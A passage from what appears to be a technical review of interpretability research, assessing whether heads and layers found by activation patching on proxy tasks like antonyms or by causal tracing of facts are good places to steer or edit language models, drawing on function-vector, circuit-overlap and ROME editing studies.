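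In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, antonym vectors gave an accuracy of 0.738 on their own wording and 0.744 on the others. For plurals and past tenses, the accuracy on other wordings was also within 0.10 of the original. The largest loss was for English-to-Spanish translation, from 0.833 to 0.656. Transfer did not differ detectably between wordings of a similar style, such as two questions, and wordings of different styles, such as a question and a line of pseudo-code. When transfer failed, it was usually because the vector was also weak on its own wording.

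The experiments differ in several ways that may explain why these results seem to conflict with those on multiple choice. All of Nadaf's wordings name the task, so the model could often have answered without a vector, and the vector only had to strengthen a request already in the prompt. None of the wordings is multiple-choice, so the answer is always a word. Nadaf also built the vectors differently, by averaging the whole residual stream on prompts with examples and subtracting the average on prompts without them, with no selection of heads. Together, the two studies suggest that an antonym vector still works well when the wording changes but works poorly when the kind of answer changes.

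Nadaf also found that the angle between two vectors barely predicts whether one can replace the other. After accounting for the pair's task, the angle explains at most another 1.1% of the variance in transfer accuracy. Two nearly orthogonal vectors could therefore still have the same effect on a model. The vectors' effects on the model's output, such as making it print a bracket after "salty", are better evidence that function vectors change with the format.

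Results were poor on the tasks in the study that are closest to values. One asked the model to rewrite a phrase with the opposite sentiment, a kind of antonym task for value judgments. Nadaf also tested whether patching the residual stream at a single layer could make a vector from the wrong wording work like one from the right wording. For antonyms and three other well-steered tasks, this worked completely at some layer in four or five of the six models. For reversing sentiment, it had no effect at any layer in five of the six. If the site that works for single-word opposites doesn't carry over to phrases with opposite sentiment, there is less reason to expect it to carry over to fair treatment in a story. But the vectors for reversing sentiment were weak, so there was little effect to locate.

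One part of the study needs care, because it appears to answer the main question of whether patching shows where to steer. Nadaf writes that the layers where patching recovers the most are also the layers where adding the vector works best. But the study gives several different accounts of the best steering layers:

- The abstract puts them at layers 2 to 8.
- The section on layers gives an average of 11.0 for antonyms in the base Llama model, and 5.2 for country capitals in its instruction-tuned version.
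- The patching section gives layers 12 to 18 for the base model and 24 to 32 for the instruction-tuned one.

In the study's own results, the steering and patching layers are at least close for antonyms in the base model, but about 20 layers apart for capitals in the instruction-tuned model. The capitals result contradicts the claim that the layers coincide, so that claim is not safe to rely on.

### Heads that help with antonyms and hurt on other tasks

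Even a head that matters for two tasks can help with one and get in the way of the other. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked at this in three small Pythia models. The main tasks show the model four pairs of numbers with a label, followed by a fifth pair to label:

3,5,A  1,2,B  4,5,A  2,3,B  6,3,

A hidden rule might be that the label is A whenever the two numbers add up to more than 7. Wang picked out heads whose contribution depended on the labels in the examples and tested whether each one pushed toward the right label or away from it. Wang calls the first kind writers and the second kind cancellers. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and type of rule. But accuracy started at 55% to 61% with only two labels to choose from, so the cancellers were interfering with an ability the models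 barely had.

Wang then tested the same heads from the smallest model, Pythia-410M, on antonyms. The clearest canceller, head 4 in layer 11, had opposed the right answer on both types of rule. On antonym prompts, removing it lowered the right answer's score by 0.069 logits, so it slightly supported that answer. Removing it made no clear difference on country capitals.

Removing a group of six cancellers found on one of the rule tasks had a much larger effect, lowering the score of the right antonym by 1.56. Three of the six were also the cancellers for the other type of rule, and removing only those three had almost no effect on antonyms. Most of the support for the right antonym must therefore have come from the other three, either alone or in combination with the first three. On capitals, the group of six still worked against the right answer.

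Wang did not choose the heads by their average indirect effect, so they may not be the ones that would go into a function vector. But the result suggests that reusing sites is risky. Some of these heads do help with antonyms, so an antonym search would score them as helpful, and a researcher who then amplified them on a rule task would make the model worse at that task. Ranking heads without regard to the direction of their effect is riskier still. When Wang ranked heads by the size of their effect alone, the top 20 included 9 of the 14 cancellers and only 1 of the 27 writers for one type of rule, counted over the three models. For the other type, the top 20 included 16 of the 27 writers and only 1 of the 13 cancellers.

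### Two nearly separate sets of heads for antonyms

Adler and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the heads that can make a model produce antonyms are where the model handles antonyms. They chose heads in Gemma-2-2B by patching and also by a measure that needs no corrupted prompts. For the second measure, they worked out what each head usually adds to the stream at a colon in ordinary text, and subtracted this from what it adds at the final colon of an antonym prompt such as "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:". The heads with the largest difference behave most unusually on the task.

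For antonyms, the two top-ten lists shared only two heads. Adler and colleagues then summed the average outputs of the heads in each list to make a vector, and added it to prompts without examples. The table shows the share of correct answers on 120 test prompts per task.

| Task | Heads in common, out of 10 | Heads chosen by patching | Heads chosen by unusual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 2 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
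| Country to capital | 2–3 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 3 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Country to language | 2 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Country to currency | 2–3 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| English to French | 2 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

Both sets of heads steer antonyms, and the set that patching did not choose does better when the heads' outputs are added as one summed vector. When Adler and colleagues instead added each head's output at that head's own layer, the two sets scored about the same, at 0.79 and 0.77. The choice of heads hardly mattered for antonyms in this model, but it made a very large difference for capitals, where only the patching set worked well under either method.

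The two sets are also at different depths, with the patching heads concentrated in layers 12 to 15 of the model's 26 and the others mostly in layers 6 to 9. A researcher who used antonyms to choose a layer for steering fairness could therefore choose either region, depending on the search method, and cite successful antonym steering to support either choice. The two methods agreed better in GPT-J, where they shared seven of ten heads on antonyms and steered equally well.

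Antonyms may also be a poor task for patching. A model can often guess an antonym from the question word alone. In Gemma-2-2B, the right antonym had an average probability of 0.35 on corrupted prompts, compared with 0.17 for capitals and 0.04 for translation. That leaves less room for a head to show an effect, and Adler and colleagues found the rankings noisier on tasks with guessable answers. Antonyms are easy to score because they contrast clearly, but that contrast probably also makes it harder to tell which heads matter.

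### What such a head might do in a hiring story

None of these studies tested the heads on a prompt about fairness, so we can only infer from word tasks what they would do there. The story of the recruiter choosing between Morgan and Estupinan contains no worked examples, and the heads in a function vector read mostly from the answers in such examples. They will still add something to the residual stream, as every head does at every token, but there is no demonstrated rule for them to pass on.

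The story also differs from an open-ended antonym prompt in the kind of answer it requires. The antonym prompt requires a new word, while the recruiter chooses between two names already in the prompt. In the 2025 study, Opiełka and colleagues compared the outputs of function-vector heads with several features of the prompt and found them most sensitive to whether the model has to find the answer in the prompt or come up with a new word. Going by the multiple-choice results, that difference alone could change much of what the heads output.

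Adding the antonym vector to the story would most likely produce a stray opposite, as in the sentences where the model was prompted for a synonym and gave an antonym. It would also be unclear which word the model should reverse. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J on giving the antonym of the last word in a list. A vector built for that task succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 25% for the model when it was given ten examples. A story has far more words than a short list, and reversing one of them is not particularly likely to make the recruiter fairer.

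The heads would be more relevant to fairness if the prompt showed a series of earlier hiring decisions. If the recruiter had chosen the Christian candidate four times in a row, heads that pick up rules from examples could well help the model continue that pattern. They could equally well help it continue a pattern of hiring on merit, so strengthening them would favor whatever rule the examples showed. Some heads that support antonyms oppose the right answer on rule tasks, so the direction of a given head's effect would also need testing.

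Niranjan and colleagues took only layer numbers from their antonym search, and a fairness vector might work at those layers for reasons unrelated to opposites. An easy check would be to repeat the layer search with plurals or capitals. If that search found the same layers, there would be no reason to attribute any success in steering fairness to the use of antonyms.

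## Do different tasks depend on the same heads and layers?

A layer search with plurals would find the same layers as a search with antonyms only if the two tasks rely on the same parts of the model. Similarly, steering fairness at a site found with antonyms depends on overlap between the parts used for antonyms and those used for fairness. No published study appears to have measured that overlap, but researchers have compared many other pairs of tasks. Some report that most of the important parts are the same, and others that a circuit for one task is nearly useless for another. These results conflict less than they seem to, because different studies count attention heads, MLP blocks, single neurons, or the connections between parts.

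### Two tasks that share most of their heads

An early, hopeful result came from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which compared two tasks in GPT-2 medium. The name task works like the earlier example with John and Mary. The prompt mentions Matthew and Robert at school, then ends with "Robert gave a ring to", and the correct next word is "Matthew". The model ranked the correct name above the other every time. In the color task, the prompt mentions a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the color of the pencil. The model always named one of the three colors, but it picked the right one only 49.6% of the time.

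Although the two prompts look very different, both tasks require the model to choose between several items in the prompt and copy one. Merullo and colleagues traced the circuits with path patching, a variant of activation patching that measures how one part of the model affects another specific part. They started from the heads that directly affect the answer and worked backward.

In the name task, some heads detect that "Robert" appears twice. Inhibition heads then signal the mover heads to ignore "Robert", and the mover heads copy the remaining name, "Matthew", into the prediction. In the color task, many of the same heads detect that "pencil" appears twice. Content gatherer heads, rather than inhibition heads, then pass on which object the question is about, and largely the same mover heads copy that object's color. Of the 32 heads that mattered for at least one task, 25 (78%) mattered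 for both.

The shared heads also did the same jobs in both tasks, which suggested a reusable algorithm. If the algorithm is reusable, knowledge of the name circuit should help to fix the model's errors on the color task. Merullo and colleagues noticed that the inhibition heads were active in the color task but spread their attention over all the colors. They forced three of these heads to attend only to the two wrong colors, and did the same with another head that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. The mover heads also paid less attention to the wrong colors, as expected from the name circuit.

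This is good evidence that a proxy task can show where to intervene. The name task may even have led to sites that a search on the color task would have missed. In the color task, patching the inhibition heads slightly improved the model's preference for the right answer, so an ordinary ranking would have marked them as mildly harmful. However, Merullo and colleagues had to specify which colors were wrong when they intervened on the heads, which requires knowing the answer. They also chose the two tasks because they expected both to need similar processing.

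Other tasks overlapped less. When the model had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, the circuit had 18 parts. Four of them (22%) also belonged to the color circuit and three (17%) to the name circuit. But nine of the 18 were MLP blocks, and the search on the name and color tasks had scored only heads. If we count only the nine heads, the overlaps rise to 44% and 33%, still well below 78%.

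### Parts that matter for every task

A part can appear in two circuits because the model uses the same algorithm for both tasks, or because it needs that part for almost everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tried to distinguish these cases. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the name task, a multiple-choice question about the colors of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

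To find a task's circuit, they scored every head and MLP block on each of 1,000 examples of the task and kept those that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They did this once with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and once with relevance patching (RelP). Both methods use gradients to estimate what activation patching would find, which is much faster than patching each part separately.

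They then removed each circuit by setting its outputs to zero, and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of every task. If a circuit is specific to its task, removing it should hurt that task more than removing some other task's circuit would. They measure this with the specificity gap:

specificity gap for task A = drop in accuracy on A without A's own circuit − average drop in accuracy on A without each of the other five circuits

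For example, if addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 58 points without the others, the gap is 2 points. The table shows the average gaps in percentage points.

| What the circuit consists of | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Single neurons inside MLP blocks | 29.4 | 26.8 |

With EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit hurt performance about as much as removing the task's own. The 5.4-point gap for RelP comes entirely from the two Gemma models, whose gaps were about 13 points. The gaps for the other three models were within about a point of zero. The pattern stayed the same when Li and Subramani replaced the outputs with average values instead of zeros.

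The circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, except on the name task, where removing the task's own neuron circuit did not change accuracy. But the neurons that matter vary greatly from one example to the next. With EAP-IG, a task's neuron circuit covered a median of 3.9% of the neurons that mattered for a single example, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks. Neither kind of circuit was therefore both specific to a task and stable across examples.

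Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into shared parts and parts exclusive to one task, this time counting only parts that were selected in every example. For every task except addition, removing the shared parts did the most damage. Removing the parts exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. Removing the parts exclusive to any other task generally hurt the remaining tasks at least as much as that task. Addition evidently relies on some parts that matter much less to other tasks, so it is a poor guide to how specialized the parts behind those tasks are.

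The scoring method affected which parts were in a circuit more than the task did. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of parts in both by the number in either, so 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. Adler and colleagues had a similar result for antonyms in Gemma-2-2B, where two ways of choosing ten heads agreed on just two. A researcher would therefore need to know whether different methods agree on antonyms before asking whether antonyms and fairness depend on the same heads and layers.

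EAP-IG is probably more trustworthy than RelP here, because removing its circuits lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number and type of parts chosen at random. The difference was 56% of the original accuracy for EAP-IG and 11% for RelP.

### Mostly MLP blocks, and only a few heads

In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks and 3 of its 672 attention heads belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Each task's circuit contained roughly 30 to 45 heads, so most of the heads that mattered for one task did not matter for all six.

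The three shared heads seem to have general roles. One sends most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, where models often put attention that has no use elsewhere. Another attends to the tokens that matter for the task, such as the digits in an addition problem or the names in the name task. Li and Subramani did not examine what the 14 MLP blocks do.

In the Gemma models, MLP blocks made up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma-2-2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and the 10% cutoff keeps about 24 parts, so if MLP blocks score highest on every task, the circuits will look almost the same. The near-zero specificity gap is therefore stronger evidence about MLP blocks than about heads. Niranjan and colleagues scored only heads in their antonym search, so the heads they found could be more specific to antonyms than a gap of 0.7 suggests, and therefore less likely to matter for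 fairness.

Li and Subramani caution that their results apply less directly to interventions that change a direction in the activations instead of a whole component. Setting an MLP block to zero deletes everything it contributes, but two tasks could use different directions at the same site. Adding a fairness vector to the residual stream after a block that many tasks share might therefore leave arithmetic mostly intact. The neuron results make this plausible, since they show that tasks can depend on different neurons inside the same MLP block. All six tasks also have a single short answer, and Li and Subramani did not test free-form writing or models above 4 billion parameters.

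### Why other studies find separate circuits

Two other studies from 2026 seem to contradict this picture, because they find that circuits for different tasks are largely separate. Both define a circuit by the connections between parts and test whether one task's circuit is enough to perform another. They run the model on a clean prompt from the second task, keep the activity on the connections in the first task's circuit, and overwrite all other connections with values from a corrupted prompt. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted run.

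Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested an addition circuit and a box circuit on both tasks. In the box task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. The box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition.

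*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared ten tasks in five models. The circuits for calculating with digits and with number words were similar, but the arithmetic circuits were little use for grammar tasks. Two of the tasks seem similar. In one, the model has to say which term of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. In the other, it has to find the head word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. Both require working out which elements belong together, yet neither task's circuit could do the other task. Using antonyms as a proxy for fairness relies on a looser analogy, between opposite words and opposed values, so it needs more support than the resemblance.

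The disagreement with Li and Subramani comes largely from the tests. If two tasks both need a certain MLP block, removing it will damage both. But each task may also need other parts, so keeping only one task's circuit will still break the other task. Rai and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they ran a search on an equal mix of addition and box prompts, 28% of the connections it found belonged to both single-task circuits, even though neither circuit could do the other's task. Kisako and colleagues also warn that low overlap does not prove independence, because a few shared connections may account for much of the performance.

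Removing parts is the more relevant test for choosing where to steer, since researchers steer at a head or a layer, not at a connection. But the tests of whether a circuit is enough on its own show that a search on one task can miss much of what another task requires.

A circuit found for one version of a task can work poorly on another version of the same task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and compared 136 pairs of variants. In only 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Antonyms and a hiring story differ much more than those two kinds of question.

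### Choosing heads on one task and testing them on another

Comparing circuits tests only indirectly whether a proxy task can be used to choose heads for a target task. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested this directly in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They chose the same number of heads using each task, then compared the two sets on the same target prompts.

The proxy prompts consist mainly of 200 Bs and Cs in varying proportions, followed by 50 As, and end with a cue to answer yes or no, though neither answer is correct. Changing the number of Bs from 50 to 150 shifts the model's preference between the two answers, and the search is for the heads responsible for that shift. In the target task, the model reads sixteen short reports about, for example, whether an item is open or closed, and then has to say whether more of them support one state than the other.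 Some reports say "not closed" instead of "open", so that both words appear equally often and counting them doesn't give the answer.

The main test used Pythia-410M, a small model that answered 77.2% of the target questions correctly. The table shows how far accuracy fell after Li and colleagues removed eight heads.

| How they chose the eight heads | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
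| On the reports themselves | 15.2 |
| On strings of letters | 8.2 |
| At random, with the same number from each layer | 0.8 |

The proxy did clearly better than chance but clearly worse than a search on the target. Li and colleagues also combined the effects of removing and patching the heads into one score. On that score, the heads found on letters beat random heads by 0.555 times as much as the heads found on reports did. When they repeated the test with more subject matter in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and GPT-2, the average ratio for each model was between 0.44 and 0.56.

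This is the best evidence so far that sites found on an artificial task can matter for a more natural one. However, both tasks involve weighing two kinds of evidence and end in yes or no. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may help produce the yes or no rather than weigh the evidence. Another of their experiments makes this a serious possibility. They chose heads on letter strings where the two possible answers were "various" and "successful", then changed the answer words. Removing these heads eliminated 77% of the effect when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". Antonym prompts and hiring stories don't share even an answer format.

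The random heads came from the same layers as the chosen ones, so the advantage came from the choice of heads within those layers. Niranjan and colleagues kept only the layer numbers from their search and steered the whole residual stream, so they may have discarded the most useful part of the result. Li and colleagues also used no steering vectors in their test; they removed heads or patched them with average outputs from the target task. They showed that the choice of heads carries over, but not that the heads' outputs on letters would help on reports.

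### Can a head carry an operation into another prompt?

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether a head's output can move an operation, such as addition, from one prompt to another. The study covers three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of problem: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke looked for heads whose removal hurt one kind of problem more than any other. This worked cleanly in 13 of 18 combinations of model and problem type, counting a set of factual questions as a sixth type. So a search that compares tasks can find fairly specific heads, even though Li and Subramani's circuits were not specific.

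In Qwen2.5-7B, Quirke removed five heads, which lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875 on clock-time problems and by at most 0.486 on any other kind. Restoring the leading head's output on the words of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head. By the usual standards, this head has a role in time arithmetic. Quirke then copied its output from a prompt that asked for addition into one that asked for subtraction, and the log probability of the addition problem's answer rose by 1.209. But the corresponding rise was 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, so the head was apparently carrying general information about the source prompt rather than the instruction to add.

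Quirke ran the full test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, leaving out the factual questions, and found no head that cleanly transferred an operation. The method can detect a transferable task in some conditions. A function vector raised success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Quirke therefore does not rule out a transferable signal for an operation, which may be in other parts of the model or spread over many heads. Still, the results show that a head can matter for a task, and even be fairly specific to it, without producing an output that researchers can reuse elsewhere.

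*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) used a method closer to steering. In one example, the model sees the number 3 twice, once with a request for the number before it and once with a request for the number after it. The difference between the two activations should represent the change from "after" to "before". Shan added this difference to the residual stream on a prompt that asked for the letter after "i", to see whether the model's answer would shift from "j" toward "h".

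Shan chose 36 combinations of wording, symbols and operations in advance and tested them in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in two separate rounds. Only one combination passed both, the change from "after" to "before" between numbers and letters. Transfer may be more common than this suggests, because the model performed the underlying tasks well enough for testing in only 12 combinations in the first round and 6 in the second. But the successful case was not very specific. At layers 20 and 21, the added difference moved the model 55% of the way to the new answer. A difference of the same length taken from a wrong operation still moved it 29% of the way, so about half of the effect came from something other than the intended operation. Random directions had almost no effect.

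In this successful case, both settings used the same operation on different symbols. Steering fairness at the heads and layers found with an antonym task would mean changing the operation as well.

### The dilemma for proxy tasks

If most tasks depend on the same heads and layers, a search on antonyms will find ones that matter for fairness. But a search on plurals or addition would find them too, and changing them could affect many of the model's other behaviors. If each task depends on its own heads and layers, changing the ones found with antonyms should do less harm to other behaviors, but they may have nothing to do with fairness.

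A proxy search is most useful between these extremes, when the proxy and the target share parts that most other tasks don't use. But a search on the proxy alone can't identify such parts. The made-up figures in this table show how many points a model might lose on each task when a researcher removes one part.

| Part removed | Antonyms | Fairness | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block X | 40 | 38 | 41 |
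| Head Y | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| Head Z | 20 | 25 | 2 |

A search on antonyms ranks block X first, although block X matters just as much for arithmetic. Testing arithmetic as well, as Quirke compared different kinds of problem, would rule out block X. Head Y would then rank first, but it has almost no effect on fairness. Head Z is the part worth finding, and only a test on fairness can distinguish it from head Y.

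Shared heads and layers are less of a problem when steering along a direction. Adding a fairness vector after block X could work well if arithmetic uses different directions there. But the choice of antonyms as the search task wouldn't explain that success, because a search on arithmetic would also have ranked block X first.

Merullo and colleagues avoided the dilemma because they traced the circuits for both of their tasks. Someone who has traced the circuit for fairness already has candidate sites and may not need antonyms as a proxy. A proxy would still help if, as in the color task, a search on the target task overlooks useful heads because they work badly there. No one appears to have found heads like that for fairness.

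## Does finding where a fact is processed show where to change it?

Even a search on fairness prompts would help only if the heads and layers that matter for fairness are also good places to intervene. Researchers have tested this premise most thoroughly on factual recall, such as completing "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In these tests, the search and the intervention target the same behavior, so a mismatch between tasks can't explain any failure of the search to show where to intervene.

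### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching for facts, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The researcher adds random noise to the original prompt's vectors for "The Space Needle" instead of using a second prompt. The noise hides which landmark the prompt is about. The researcher then restores the clean activation at one token and one layer. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" is the indirect effect of that activation, also called the tracing effect.

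Hase and colleagues report that, for a similar prompt about the Space Needle, adding the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.4 (a made-up figure), the tracing effect would be 0.399, or 43% of the lost probability. A single MLP block contributes little, so researchers usually restore the outputs of five or ten neighboring blocks together.

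Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention heads in later layers then copy the information to the end of the prompt.

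### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Meng and colleagues tested this account by trying to rewrite individual facts at the sites that tracing had found. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one weight matrix W in one MLP block. They treat W as a memory that turns an input vector k, the key, into an output vector v, the value, so that Wk = v. Changing the Space Needle's city to Paris takes three steps.

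1. Find the key. Run the model on several short texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the vectors that enter W at the last token. Call the average k\*.
2. Find the value. Search for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's normal output at that token. The search also penalizes changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower.
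3. Change the matrix so that it turns k\* into v\*, while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new W by k\* gives exactly v\*.

Although ROME changes weights, its effect is close to that of a steering vector. The block adds its output to the residual stream, so replacing the old value with v\* has the same effect as adding v\* − Wk\* to the stream at that token. This addition happens only when the input contains "Space Needle". Evidence from editing is therefore relevant to steering, although ROME optimizes its vector for one particular answer.

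After ROME edited GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one on essentially all of the original prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and tokens, edits on average worked best at the last token of the subject and carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18, close to where the tracing effects were largest. They took this as confirmation that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

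### The test on 652 facts

Hase and colleagues noticed large differences between facts that are lost in the average. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For many of them, the effect was largest in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, well away from the early-to-middle layers that researchers usually edit. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit at layer 6 should work better for a fact with a large tracing effect there than for a fact with a small one.

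They used ROME to edit each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers, one layer at a time. They measured success with the rewrite score, the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.90, for example, gives a score of about 0.90. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

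They then tested how much of the variation in rewrite scores they could predict from the layer they edited, from the tracing effect at that layer, and from both together.

| Information used for the prediction | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Edited layer | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

The layer and the tracing effect together explained only 0.1% more of the variance than the layer alone. The result was similar in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. Tracing still added only 0.2% for the 74 facts with tracing effects concentrated in a few layers, so the weak result doesn't seem to be due to facts being spread across every layer.

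### Edits that resemble tracing more closely

Tracing restores a true answer, while ROME normally inserts a false one, so Hase and colleagues also tried edits closer to what tracing does. They defined five editing problems and tested each with four methods: ROME, a variant called MEMIT that spreads the change over several layers, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, and ordinary fine-tuning of five layers. The table uses their example, a prompt about a university in Madrid that should end in "Spain". The last column gives the largest increase in explained variance, in percentage points, that tracing provided for any of the four methods.

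| Editing problem | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make it answer "Spain" even when the subject is noisy | 3.2 |

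Fact forcing has little practical use, but it shares its noisy input and target with tracing. Even there, editing the same early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than choosing a layer based on each fact's trace. The erasure result is perhaps more surprising, since knowing where a model stores a fact should help remove it.

Hase and colleagues hypothesize that an edit at one layer can override information from others, though they did not test this directly. The residual stream accumulates information about the subject over many layers, so a strong enough push toward "Paris" at layer 5 could outweigh what later layers add about Seattle. They suggest that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store any given fact. If this is right, tracing can correctly identify where a model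 recalls a fact and still be of little use for choosing where to change it.

### Was there much to predict?

A correlation near zero means less if almost every edit succeeds, and ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tried except the last. Going by the prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report, the rewrite scores have a standard deviation of about 0.32, which is roughly what eight layers scoring near 1 and a ninth near 0 would give. Most of the 94.7% therefore seems to come from the failure of edits at the last layer. Scores varied little among the other eight layers, so there was little for either the layer or the tracing effect to explain.

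But the result doesn't depend entirely on ROME's high scores. Success on paraphrases varied much more, and the layer explained only 27.9% of that variation. Although most of the variation remained unexplained, adding the tracing results explained just 2.4 percentage points more. The paraphrase results therefore support the claim that tracing barely helps predict which facts are easy to edit at a given layer, but they give less support to the claim that an edit's success depends almost entirely on the choice of layer.

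### One fact or the average fact

Someone who uses antonyms to choose a layer for steering fairness picks one layer from an average over many prompts, rather than a new layer for each prompt. This is closer to what Meng and colleagues did than to the test on 652 facts. Average tracing effects could correctly identify the middle layers even if the trace of a single fact is useless.

Single traces seem to be unstable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring where models process facts, tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". These are only a few examples. But if rewording a prompt often moves the peak by four to eight layers, a single trace is a poor measurement, which alone would weaken its correlation with any other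 measure. Averaging over hundreds of facts would remove much of this noise.

At least for facts, editing at one fixed layer usually loses little on average compared with choosing the best layer for each fact. The best evidence comes from *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026), which used a refined version of ROME to edit facts from five datasets at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. On the CounterFact dataset, Llama 2 scored 1.000 with the best layer for each fact and 0.9995 with the best single layer for all facts. The loss was clearest on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, where using a single layer lowered Gemma 3's score from 0.930 to 0.854.

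A small sample was also enough to find a good layer. Datta and colleagues tried editing each layer of GPT-2 XL on about a tenth of the facts in one dataset, and layer 15 scored best. On the remaining facts it scored 0.996, compared with 0.999 for layer 19, the best layer there. They call the sample a proxy set, but it contains the same kind of task as the test, and they chose the layer by editing rather than by tracing. The result is good support for testing an intervention on a sample of the target behavior, but much weaker support for searching on another task.

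In these experiments, layers chosen by average tracing effects did better than random layers, but usually worse than layers chosen by comparing the model's gradients for the old and new answers. On WikiBio in GPT-2 XL, the rewrite score was 0.689 at the layer chosen by tracing, 0.748 at the one chosen by gradients, and 0.826 at the best layer.

The best layer also depends on the measure. For Gemma 3 on CounterFact, layer 35 was best for producing the new answer, layer 40 for carrying it over to a paraphrase, and layer 0 for leaving other facts unchanged. Choosing the best site for fairness is likely to involve the same trade-off.

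Average tracing can also be more useful in one model than in another of similar size. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA-8B, the rank correlation across layers between average tracing effects and edit success was 0.98. In Dream-7B, tracing effects declined after the early-to-middle layers, but edit success did not follow the same curve. Noise in the tracing method is unlikely to explain this mismatch, because two other ways of locating facts in Dream agreed almost perfectly with tracing. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by measuring edit success directly.

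Other papers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) presents a new editing method and uses average tracing effects to pick six neighboring layers in each model, such as layers 2 to 7 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses tracing to choose layers 3 to 10 in Gemma-2-2B, but also sensibly checks that choice by comparing eight candidate ranges on 1,000 facts.

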